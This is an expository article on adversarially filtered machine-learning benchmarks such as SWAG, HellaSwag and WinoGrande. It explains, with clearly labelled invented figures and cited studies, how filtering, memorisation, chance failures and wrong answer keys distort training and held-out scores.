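# Whether training scores on adversarially filtered benchmarks measure generalisation

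## How adversarial filtering works and which scores it affects

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure what a machine-learning model can do. Adversarial filtering means choosing examples for a dataset by whether a given model or solver fails them. Many benchmark builders do this by collecting more problems than they need, running an existing model on all of them, and publishing only the ones it gets wrong. This reliably produces hard tests, but it also makes their scores harder to interpret, especially when a model has been trained on examples that survived the filter.

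### Training scores and held-out scores

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces all of benchmarking to one trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. The training score is a model's accuracy (or its reward, if it learned by trial and error) on the examples it learned from. The held-out score is the same quantity on examples not used in training.

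The textbook chapter *Generalization* gives the statistical reason for trusting only the held-out score. A finished model does not depend on the test set, so scoring it there amounts to estimating an average from a random sample. The training score is a biased estimate of how the model will do on new examples, because training adjusted the model to do well on exactly the examples being scored. A sufficiently flexible model can fit even randomly assigned labels, and its perfect training score then gives no information about its performance on new data. Modern neural networks are that flexible, but they also often generalise well, so a high training score does not indicate poor generalisation either.

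Memorisation means getting an example right only because that example was in the training data. The chapter's illustration is a student who learns the answers to past exam papers by heart and sits next to a student who has picked up the patterns behind them. If the exam recycles old questions, the memoriser scores 100% and beats the other student's 90%. On fresh questions the second student may still get 90%, while the memoriser may have nothing to offer. The generalisation gap puts a number on the difference:

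generalisation gap = training score − held-out score, on examples chosen in the same way.

Most projects also set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model before choosing one. Without it, they would choose by test score, and the test set would gradually start to function as training data. Language models also carry a risk of contamination, where the training data includes test examples or close copies of them, so the test set is no longer really held out.

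The standard recipe, as Potts teaches it to students in *Analysis methods in NLP*, also requires creating the dataset "from a single process" before dividing it. A held-out score estimates performance on new examples from that same process, but filtering changes the process.

### A filter at work

Take some invented numbers. A builder has 1,000 questions, and an existing model answers 800 of them correctly. The builder throws those 800 away and publishes the other 200. The 1,000 questions are the source pool, the existing model is the adversary, the 200 survivors are the filtered set, and the keep rate is 20%. The adversary's accuracy on the source pool is 80%. On the filtered set it is zero, because the builder selected for exactly that. (A second run would probably land a little above zero, since some of the 200 failures were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: results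 selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when somebody measures them again.)

A team then trains a new model on the 200 surviving questions until it gets 190 right, a training score of 95%. The builder writes another 1,000 questions in the same way and filters them with the same adversary, and 200 survive again. The new model gets 120 of these right, so its held-out score on filtered questions is 60% and the generalisation gap is 35 percentage points. It also gets 720 right out of the 800 new questions that the adversary could answer, which brings its total to 840 out of 1,000, or 84%.

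The 95% overstates the model's ability because the model had already seen those questions. The filter had removed questions that tend to be easy for models, so the 60% understates the model's ability on questions of this general kind by 24 points.

### Why builders filter

One motive for adversarial filtering is to remove shortcuts. People who write thousands of test questions fall into habits that models learn. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", where the model must decide what "they" refers to. The word "predators" appears with lions far more often than with zebras, so a model can answer correctly without analysing the sentence. If a simple model succeeds on a question, there is some reason to suspect a shortcut, and a filter removes the question without anyone having to identify the shortcut.

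The other motive for adversarial filtering is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level observed on it. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) recalls that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, had to leave out most of the tasks submitted in 2019 because BERT, a 2018 Google language model, already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowd workers on them. Filtering against the current best model guarantees some room for improvement, at least for a while.

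Bowman and Dahl think the drawbacks of filtering outweigh its benefits. A filter can remove questions that test skills the task requires if the adversary already has those skills, which leaves an unbalanced test of the task. They also point to a perverse incentive. A new model can rank higher by making different mistakes from the adversary's, even if it makes no fewer, because the filter may have removed the questions that would expose its mistakes.

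### From SWAG to frontier models

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gave the method its name and first used it on a large scale. Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, one of them real. In one example, a woman sits down at a piano, and the possible endings include her setting her fingers on the keys and her sitting on a bench as her sister plays with the doll. A language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the filter selected which ones to use. In each round, it split the data at random and trained a set of classifiers on one part. In the other part, it replaced wrong endings that the classifiers could easily tell from the real one with endings that they could not. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over many rounds. Crowd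 workers then checked the results. The filter selected only wrong endings and did not change the captions, so SWAG has no keep rate for questions in the sense of the example above.

Its builders also wrote down what they were aiming at. A dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ examples is adversarial for a model $f$ if the average error

$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^{*}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

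is high, where $L$ is the loss and $\theta_i^{*}$ are the settings that the model reaches after training on every example except number $i$. In words, the model fails on each example after learning from all the others. The definition puts no limit on the training score. A dataset that meets it perfectly could still let the adversary reach 100% on the examples it trained on.

When SWAG was released, people answered 88% of its questions correctly and the best models answered fewer than 60%. BERT reached 86.7% within months. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated this result in *HellaSwag* by removing or scrambling parts of the questions. Given only the four endings, without the caption, BERT still scored 74.8%. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Much of BERT's success evidently came from the style of the machine-written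 endings, which the original classifiers had been too weak to detect. The team therefore rebuilt the dataset with BERT as the adversary and a stronger language model to generate the wrong endings. On the new dataset, people scored 95.6%, while BERT scored 47.3% even after training on questions from the same source.

WinoGrande applied the filter to whole questions instead of wrong answers. An algorithm called AFLite kept 12,282 of some 47,000 crowd-written pronoun puzzles, about a quarter. The best model at the time, RoBERTa, scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, against 94.0% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a later system at 91.2%, but judges that commonsense reasoning had made little progress in the meantime. The test answers are not public, so, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes, researchers have since started reporting results on the validation set, whose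 answers anyone can download.

Recent benchmarks apply the same idea with frontier models as adversaries, though their rules vary. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discarded multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered correctly. *ARCH-B* (2026) ran four models over 2,200 candidate questions and sent the 1,013 that at most two models had solved to human reviewers. Exactly two models had solved 610 of these, so the questions sent for review were not equally hard. No model had solved 147 of them, and *ARCH-B* wanted people to check these because a question can defeat every model by being ambiguous or wrong.

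### Where the filter acts

What anyone can learn from a score depends on which examples went through the filter.

In SWAG, HellaSwag and the filtered part of WinoGrande, filtering came before the split into training and test sets. Training and test examples therefore come from the same process, so subtracting the held-out score from the training score gives a true generalisation gap for filtered examples. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) stresses that AFLite also filters before the split. The filtered data alone cannot show how well a model would do on the source pool. WinoGrande is more useful than most such datasets because its builders also released the discarded questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set after training on 40,938 questions, including discarded ones, but did no better than chance after training on only the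 9,248 filtered questions. The amount of data cannot explain this difference, since training on 10,234 questions from the larger collection was enough for 74.7%. The model evidently learned something from the discarded questions that helps it answer the filtered ones, which casts doubt on the idea that the filter removed only shortcuts.

A builder can instead filter the test set only. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this deliberately in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, keeping the evaluation examples from influencing the filter's own classifiers. A builder who keeps the full test set can then directly compare one model's scores before and after filtering. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from a large collection of documents, removed the questions that two frontier agents both got right, which left 133 of 246,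 and kept all 246 as a companion set. Comparing an unfiltered training score with a filtered test score is best avoided, because the two differ both in whether the model has seen the examples and in how hard the examples are, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

Developers often filter only the training pool when models learn from rewards. A model learns little from problems it always solves, so developers select problems by pass rate, the share of repeated attempts at one problem that a model gets right. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related rule that dropped questions a model could answer without search tools, since it might have memorised the answers. If the test set is unchanged, held-out scores keep their ordinary meaning. Developers can then measure the effect of filtering by training one model on the filtered pool and another on a random sample of equal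 size, and comparing them on the same test. Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 182,000 examples in each training set. The training score comes from a harder mix of problems than the held-out score, so it can be the lower of the two even when the model has memorised a fair amount.

Some filtered sets have no split between training and test data, including one collection of hard levels for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Benchmarks built only for testing often lack one too. Anyone who trains on the whole set has no held-out score to compare with the training score. Withholding a random part before training solves this, provided that near-copies are either all used for training or all withheld. Generating new test examples also works if the benchmark's builders provide a way to do so. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates its questions with a program, then filters them with a model.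 It proposes using the same pipeline to make training data, so new test questions would take little effort to produce.

### What a training score might mislead about

People use "generalisation" in three senses when they argue about filtered benchmarks, and a training score can measure it fairly well in one sense but badly in another.

The narrowest question concerns new examples that have passed the same filter. The generalisation gap fully answers this question, and apart from chance, the training score can only be wrong by being too high. In the invented case, it was 35 points too high.

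Generalisation to the source pool means performance on new examples as they stood before filtering. The error now has two parts:

training score − pool score = (training score − held-out filtered score) + (held-out filtered score − pool score).

With the invented figures, the training score is 95 − 84 = 11 points higher than the pool score, because memorisation raises it by 35 points and the filter lowers it by 24. The difference can also be negative. If the team had stopped training early, with 75% on the training questions and the other scores unchanged, the training score would have been 9 points lower than the pool score.

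In its broadest sense, generalisation concerns the skill that the benchmark exists to measure, such as commonsense reasoning or planning. Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task, the ability that researchers want a model to have, from a benchmark, which is one dataset and one way of scoring it. They see no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task. Even a score on properly held-out questions may not measure the skill. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG questions it had not trained on, yet a BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which poses the same kind of problem. Part of that drop reflects a skill BERT never had, and part reflects the filter, because HellaSwag's builders used BERT as the adversary to choose the wrong answers.

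## What statistics predicts about scores on filtered examples

Elementary probability gives the amount by which memorisation raises a training score and filtering lowers it. It also shows that some examples survive a filter because the adversary answered them wrongly by chance, and others because their answer keys are wrong. All the worked examples below use invented numbers, while figures from real benchmarks and experiments are attributed to their sources.

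### Recovering the source score

Every example in a source pool is either kept or removed. If k is the keep rate, then for any model

source accuracy = k × accuracy on kept items + (1 − k) × accuracy on removed items.

In the earlier example, this is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84%. Rearranging the formula shows how far the filter lowers a score:

source accuracy − kept accuracy = (1 − k) × (removed accuracy − kept accuracy).

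The second version shows that a filter lowers a model's score only if the model does worse on the questions the adversary missed than on the ones it solved. Most models do, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. But a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the adversary's would score the same on both groups. The gap is largest for close relatives of the adversary. Phang and colleagues found no case where a model moved up the ranking after they filtered with an adversary built from the same pretrained model.

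We can infer very little about a model's accuracy on the source pool from its score on the kept items alone. Suppose the filter keeps 13.85% of the items and a model gets 55% of those right. Its accuracy on the removed items could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its accuracy on the source pool could be anything from 7.6% to 93.8%. Nobody would expect the bottom of that range in practice, but the score on the kept items cannot rule it out.

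With the earlier numbers, 200 randomly sampled removed questions and 200 fresh kept ones would be enough to estimate the source accuracy to within about four percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. This estimate is impossible if the benchmark's builder has deleted the removed questions.

The general technique, importance sampling, draws examples from one distribution and weights each by how much more or less common it is in the distribution of interest. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) applies it to image classifiers. Its "adversarial examples" are photographs shifted slightly until the classifier made a mistake, whereas a filter selects examples without altering them. The weighted error rate on the altered photographs is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary error rate, provided that the sampling has some chance of reaching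 every example that the model gets wrong and that the model is independent of the sample.

A filtered set fails the first condition for almost every model, because removed items have no chance of appearing in it and weighting the remaining items cannot make up for them. The one exception is an adversary that always gives the same answer to the same question. The filtered set contains all of its mistakes, so its error rate on the source pool equals the keep rate.

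Training on the filtered set breaks the second condition, and weighting cannot repair that either. Werpachowski and colleagues used this failure to test whether a model depends on the photographs it is scored on. If the weighted and unweighted error rates on those photographs differ by more than chance allows, it probably does. With confidence close to 100%, their test detected that every classifier they examined depended on its own training photographs. They found no sign that two standard classifiers depended on the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, even though researchers had chosen models by their scores on that test set for years.

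### Items that survive by bad luck

Language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence that a question is hard. Suppose that in a pool of 10,000 questions, 80% are easy for the adversary, 15% are moderately hard and 5% are hard. The benchmark builder gives the adversary one attempt at each question and keeps the questions it gets wrong.

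| Type of item | Number in pool | Adversary's pass rate | Expected to survive | Of these, solved on a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 98% | 160 | 157 |
| Middling | 1,500 | 50% | 750 | 375 |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 475 | 24 |
| All | 10,000 | 86.15% | 1,385 | 556 |

Filtering keeps 13.85% of the examples, or 1,385, and the adversary scores 0% on these by construction. If the same adversary attempts them again, with no changes or training, it solves about 556 of them (40%) because of regression to the mean. Only about a third of the survivors are hard items. More than half are items that the adversary had about an even chance of solving and happened to get wrong during filtering.

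Writing p for the adversary's pass rate on an item, the expected score on the second run is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)} \;=\; \text{average of } p \;-\; \frac{\text{variance of } p}{k},$$

with the averages and the variance taken over the whole pool. The right-hand side separates what is real from what is luck. The adversary's score fell by 86 points, from 86% on the pool to 0% on the filtered set. Of those, 46 points reflect a real change in the mix of items, and they would still be missing on the second run. The other 40 points were bad luck.

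A second model that had the same pass rate as the adversary on every item, but played no part in the filtering, would score 40% on the filtered set at its first attempt. A leaderboard that carried over the adversary's 0% from the filtering run would put these two equally good models 40 points apart. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) classifies scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs as a form of circular analysis.

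The other consequence is that using the filtering run as the baseline exaggerates the gain from training. Suppose the adversary is trained on some of the survivors and then scores 60% on survivors it has not seen. Training seems to have added 60 points compared with the 0% from the filtering run, but it added only 20 compared with the 40% that the untrained model scores on a fresh run. Measuring the gain from training therefore requires a fresh run of the untrained model.

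*Humanity's Last Exam* provides a real example. Its organisers forwarded exact-answer questions to human reviewers only if several frontier models had failed them, yet the models they tested on the finished exam scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text-only questions). The organisers attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also chose to keep questions that had passed the filter by chance, which a stricter filter would have removed.

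These scores are much lower than 40%, partly because the questions were already hard and partly because several models seldom all fail a question by luck alone. In the invented pool, requiring four straight failures would cut the adversary's score on a fresh attempt from 40% to 13%. Revising questions has the opposite effect, because each altered version gives the models another opportunity to fail by chance. The exam's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and they encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

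A filter can also be much looser than the one in the table. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its filter kept a newly written prompt if at least one of five models failed at least one of four attempts, so each prompt had 20 chances to produce a failure. If every model solved a prompt 98% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the prompt would still survive with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. So it is unsurprising that the five best models evaluated answer 96–98% of single attempts correctly, although progress must also account for some of this, since 16 of the 18 models evaluated came out after prompt collection ended. *Humanity's First Exam* describes its prompts as selected to expose blind spots, not as a uniform sample of everyday queries.

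How far a score recovers on a second run depends on how much the adversary's answers vary. An adversary that always repeats its answers would score 0% again, while an equally good model that makes different mistakes would score higher. Results from Kelly and colleagues give some idea of how consistently current models repeat their errors. Their strictest score requires a model to answer four related prompts correctly four times each. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts, and about half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes.

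The same statistics apply whenever people select results because they are extreme. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) covers the case where a researcher compares several treatments and picks the one with the best measured effect. In its numerical examples, the bias in that measured effect appears to grow with the number of treatments compared.

### Items with wrong answer keys

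Adversarial filtering can't distinguish questions with wrong answer keys from very hard questions, so it keeps both. Suppose that 2% of the keys in a pool of 10,000 questions are wrong, and that the adversary correctly answers 90% of the questions with correct keys. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, it is marked wrong on all 200 questions with wrong keys and on 980 of the other 9,800. The filtered set then has 1,180 questions, of which 200, or 17%, have wrong keys, more than eight times the original rate.

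In general, if a share w of the keys are wrong and the adversary answers a share a of the correctly keyed questions correctly, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-a)}.$$

Better adversaries raise the share of wrong keys, because they remove more of the questions with correct keys and none of those with wrong keys. If 2% of the keys in the pool are wrong, an adversary that is right 95% of the time leaves a set in which 29% are wrong. At 98% accuracy, slightly more than half are wrong. If a builder keeps filtering one pool with stronger and stronger models, most of the remaining questions will eventually have wrong keys.

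Requiring repeated failures removes items that the adversary missed by chance, but it also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, because the adversary fails those every time. If 2% of the keys in each row of the earlier table were wrong, a filter that required one failure would produce a set with about 13% wrong keys, and one that required four straight failures would produce a set with 29%.

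Wrong answers in the key limit the score a model can reach by solving the questions. A perfect solver matches the key on the 980 sound questions but not on the other 200, so it scores 83%. Now suppose a model trained on the set reaches a training score of 95%, which is 1,121 questions out of 1,180. At most 980 of these can be sound questions, so the model must be giving the key's wrong answer on at least 141 of the 200 bad ones. It most likely memorised those answers, since it could hardly have worked them out.

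This test for memorisation needs no held-out questions, only a good estimate of how many keys are wrong. However, the errors in the keys might follow a pattern, as when one contributor always confuses the same two units, and a model could learn the pattern without memorising any question. Its score on held-out filtered questions could then also exceed 83%. The adversary might also share some misconceptions with the people who wrote the keys, in which case the filter would remove some of the bad questions and raise the ceiling. A training score below the ceiling doesn't show whether a model memorised the questions, since a model could reach 80% by memorisation as easily as by reasoning.

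The invented 17% is plausible. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Models gained 7–10 points on that exam after the corrections in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a precise definition. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ a training set, and $(x_i, y_i)$ the question and answer of example $i$. Then

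$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The memorisation value of example $i$ is the probability that a model $h$ gets it right after training on the whole set, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except $i$. Both probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the model's random starting point. If 95% of models trained with a question answer it correctly, and 30% of models trained without it do, its memorisation value is 0.65. Feldman suggests calling an answer memorised when the value is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

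Subtracting the second term matters because a model often gets a training example right for reasons other than having trained on it. According to *TRAP* (2026), this kind of comparison cancels out whatever a model would learn about an example from the rest of the data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the name is such a common placeholder that the model could have produced it anyway. For the largest models they examined, 55–90% of the sequences that an older criterion would have counted as memorised were consistent with common phrasing.

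#### The link to the generalisation gap

Feldman shows that the expected generalisation gap equals the expected average memorisation value. The first term of the formula, averaged over all the training examples, gives the expected training score. The second term is the model's expected score on an example that it did not train on but that came from the same process as its training data. Averaged over examples and possible training sets, this term gives the expected held-out score of a model trained on one example fewer, which usually makes a negligible difference.

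In the earlier example, a training score of 95% and a held-out filtered score of 60% imply an average memorisation value of about 0.35. The gap does not show whether the model fully memorised 35% of the questions or partly memorised most of them.

The second term also appears in SWAG's definition of an adversarial dataset. If the error in that definition is the fraction of wrong answers, it equals one minus the average of the second term. On a dataset that met the definition perfectly, the second term would be zero for the adversary, so its training score would be entirely memorisation. Other kinds of model could still score well on such a dataset by generalising.

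Feldman's formula is harder to interpret when examples come in clusters. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to find tumours in images of prostate tissue and tested on images from other patients. The gap between training and test accuracy was 6 points for ordinary stained-tissue images and 11 points for infrared ones. The paper distinguishes two causes of such gaps, memorising single images and learning misleading patterns that many training images share. Removing one image from training would leave the shared patterns in place, so Feldman's formula could give low values while the gap stayed wide. Benchmarks with several versions of each question have the same problem, because a model trained without one version can still learn the answer from the others.

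#### Why filtered sets invite memorisation

An example can have a high memorisation value only if the second term is low, meaning that the rest of the data does not help with that example. Feldman models data as a mixture of many kinds of example, with a few common kinds and a long tail of rare ones. A training set of n examples will contain some kinds exactly once. If a model cannot work out the answer to one of these single examples from the others, it has to memorise the answer to get it right.

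His more surprising claim is that memorising one-offs is often the best policy. A one-off may belong to a kind so rare that it will never come up again, in which case remembering it is useless. It may instead belong to a kind that makes up about 1/n of all data, and then remembering it will probably help with future examples. A single example does not reveal which of these is true, so a learner that wants the benefit has to memorise both sorts. In Feldman's basic model, this gives the bound

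$$\text{expected error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-offs not learned},$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency in future data of a kind of example that appeared once in training. For 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i), about 17% of the training examples are one-offs. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

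Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. Applying the formula directly to 50,000 images would have taken millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models for each dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Images with values near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. There was far less memorisation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many similar examples of each.

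Adversarial filtering keeps much the same types of example, because what the adversary finds easy tends to be whatever is typical.

Filtering also makes common kinds of example rare. Suppose a source pool contains ten questions of one kind, and each survives with probability 13.85%, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 23%, and the chance that exactly one does is 36%. A model trained on the source pool could learn this kind of question from ten examples, but a model trained on the filtered set will often have only one, with no related examples. This lowers the second term of the formula and leaves more room for memorisation.

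Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so the same amount of computing power allows more passes over each remaining example. A team with enough computing power to show a model one million examples could go through a pool of 10,000 items 100 times, or through the 1,385 survivors about 720 times. Each pass adjusts the model towards the same answers, so after hundreds of passes over a small set of odd questions, one should expect a high training score whether or not the model has learned anything general.

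#### Memorisation can coexist with generalisation

Memorising training examples can help a model on new ones. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most-memorised 32% of ImageNet's training images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. They also found 1,298 test images that each depended heavily on one memorised training image, usually one that looked very similar. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar parts.

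This benefit may be smaller on filtered sets. Feldman's argument requires the label that the learner sees to be the one most likely to be correct, and the smaller that label's lead in probability over the alternatives, the less accuracy the learner loses by not memorising it. Feldman and Zhang describe the behaviour of neural networks as suited to data that is long-tailed and mostly free of errors. With 17% of answer keys wrong, the given answer is still the best guess, but a sizeable part of what the model memorises is false. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that memorising errors can harm a model when there are many of them. Memorisation values cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from useful rare ones because, as *SoK* (2023) points out, both score high.

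The main practical obstacle is retraining. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extended the formula to models that generate text, but training many copies of the largest models with and without particular examples is too expensive. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 additional training runs per random seed to measure 50 short sequences, even with a small model of 124 million parameters. For a benchmark score, the generalisation gap gives the average memorisation value from a single training run, if someone withheld a large enough random part of the filtered set before training.

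### When the two errors cancel

Return to the pool with a keep rate of 13.85%, and assume now that all the answer keys are correct. A model trains on some of the survivors and reaches a training score of 95%. It gets 55% of held-out survivors and 99% of removed items. Its accuracy on the source pool is

0.1385 × 55 + 0.8615 × 99 = 92.9%.

The training score is only 2 points too high because two large errors nearly cancel. Memorisation raised the score by 95 − 55 = 40 points, and the filter lowered it by 92.9 − 55 = 37.9 points.

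Other models could have the same training score and a quite different ability:

| | Training score (filtered) | Held-out score (filtered) | Score on removed items | Source accuracy | Raised by memorisation | Lowered by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 99% | 92.9% | 40 points | 37.9 points |
| Model B | 95% | 20% | 90% | 80.3% | 75 points | 60.3 points |
| Model C | 95% | 90% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 5 points | 8.2 points |

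Model B has memorised most of its training items, and its training score overstates its source accuracy by almost 15 points. Model C has memorised very little, and its training score understates its source accuracy by about 3 points. Their error rates on the source pool differ by a factor of about eleven.

The errors cancel exactly only when

training score − held-out filtered score = (1 − k) × (score on removed items − held-out filtered score),

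and nothing in the training or the filtering pushes the two sides towards each other. More passes over the training items can raise the left-hand side without any change to the filter, and a different adversary changes the keep rate and both of the scores on the right. A training score that happened to match source accuracy for one model is no reason to trust the next model's.

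## Experiments that filter a dataset and retrain models on it

The examples so far used invented figures for a model's accuracy on fresh survivors and on removed items. Several research groups have measured such figures on real data. They filtered a dataset, trained new models on what was left, and tested them on both the filtered data and other data. The best-known experiments used AFLite, the algorithm that produced WinoGrande.

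### How AFLite works

Ideally, Le Bras and colleagues would find the subset of a dataset, above some minimum size, on which simple classifiers do worst when tested on examples they have not trained on. There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite instead removes examples a batch at a time.

The filtering method first represents each example as a fixed list of numbers. To get these numbers, the team trains a neural network such as RoBERTa on a small random part of the data, runs all the other examples through it, and saves the values from the last layer before the output. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs described below, this part was 10% of the training set, and the team did not use it again. The network is not trained any further. All later classifiers are linear, meaning they classify an example using a weighted sum of its saved numbers, so training thousands of them takes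 little compute.

The filter then works in rounds. With the settings for SNLI, each round goes as follows:

1. Split the remaining examples at random into 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. Do this 64 times.
2. Train a linear classifier on each training part and record its answers on the matching test part.
3. Give every example a predictability score, which is the share of correct answers among the classifiers that did not train on it.
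4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but spare any example that scores below 0.75.
5. Stop after a round that finds fewer than 10,000 examples to remove, or when the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

AFLite's predictability score roughly estimates the second term in Feldman's definition of memorisation, but with a weaker model and less training data. AFLite therefore tends to keep the examples that could have the highest memorisation scores.

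Chance has less influence on this filter than on one that gives the adversary a single attempt at each example. Nearly 60 classifiers predict the label of each SNLI example in the first round, and about 30 still do when only 92,000 examples remain. The threshold is also fairly lenient. An example can survive even if 70% of the classifiers answer it correctly, so the filtered set can include examples that the adversary usually gets right.

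Le Bras and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial data containing a shortcut they had planted. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra numbers that revealed the class. With the circles furthest apart, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% afterwards, which is about chance. The score of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so the filter had removed the shortcut and left the real problem mostly intact.

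It also removed most of the points whose labels the team had deliberately flipped, which seems to contradict the earlier argument that filters keep wrong answer keys. Presumably the planted numbers matched the flipped labels and so made the wrong answers predictable. Errors in a real answer key will not usually be predictable in this way.

### The fall in SNLI scores

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, has about 550,000 training examples. Each is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their writing habits left clues to the correct label. A RoBERTa model that sees only the hypothesis still gets 72.0% right.

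Le Bras and colleagues argue that clues like these inflate benchmark scores, and that a score on filtered data is therefore a more accurate estimate of what a model can do. Large datasets contain many examples of a few common patterns, and a model can do well on average by exploiting these while failing on rarer cases. AFLite removes many examples of the common patterns. The remaining training and test data still match each other, and people still do well on them. In ImageNet, the remaining images are visibly more varied. Those for the monarch butterfly include a cocoon, and those for the chickadee, a small bird, include unusual poses.

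For SNLI, the team compared models trained and tested on the full data, on a random subset and on the filtered set:

| | Full SNLI (550,000 training examples) | Random subset (92,000) | Filtered set (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that a shortage of training data explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The other 26 come from two changes made together, a different training set and a harder test set. Separating their effects would require training a model on the full data and testing it on the filtered data, or the reverse. The harder test set could account for most of the fall, since Phang and colleagues also saw very large drops on SNLI when they filtered only the evaluation examples.

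Similar falls occurred on other data. RoBERTa went from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, which has the same format as SNLI but draws on more genres of text, and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the model must say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which figures belong to which dataset. The text is probably right, because the table would have a model that sees only the candidate sentence score 44.4% on filtered QNLI, a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50%.)

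These results show that RoBERTa did badly on a large group of examples despite its high average. They are weaker evidence that 62.6% is the more accurate figure.

One reason is that the human error rate nearly doubled after filtering, from 11.9% to 22.2%. If AFLite removed only shortcuts that machines exploit, people should do about as well as before. Two examples suggest why they did worse. AFLite removed a pair with an obvious answer, in which the premise is "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". It kept a pair in which the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech. The official label for the second pair is neutral, though many readers would say that the premise entails the hypothesis. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are simply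 easy.

The filter also left some shortcuts in place. The hypothesis-only model still scores 48.5% on the filtered set, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common labels. Some of that gap may arise because the filtered set's labels are less balanced, with many more neutral examples than contradictions.

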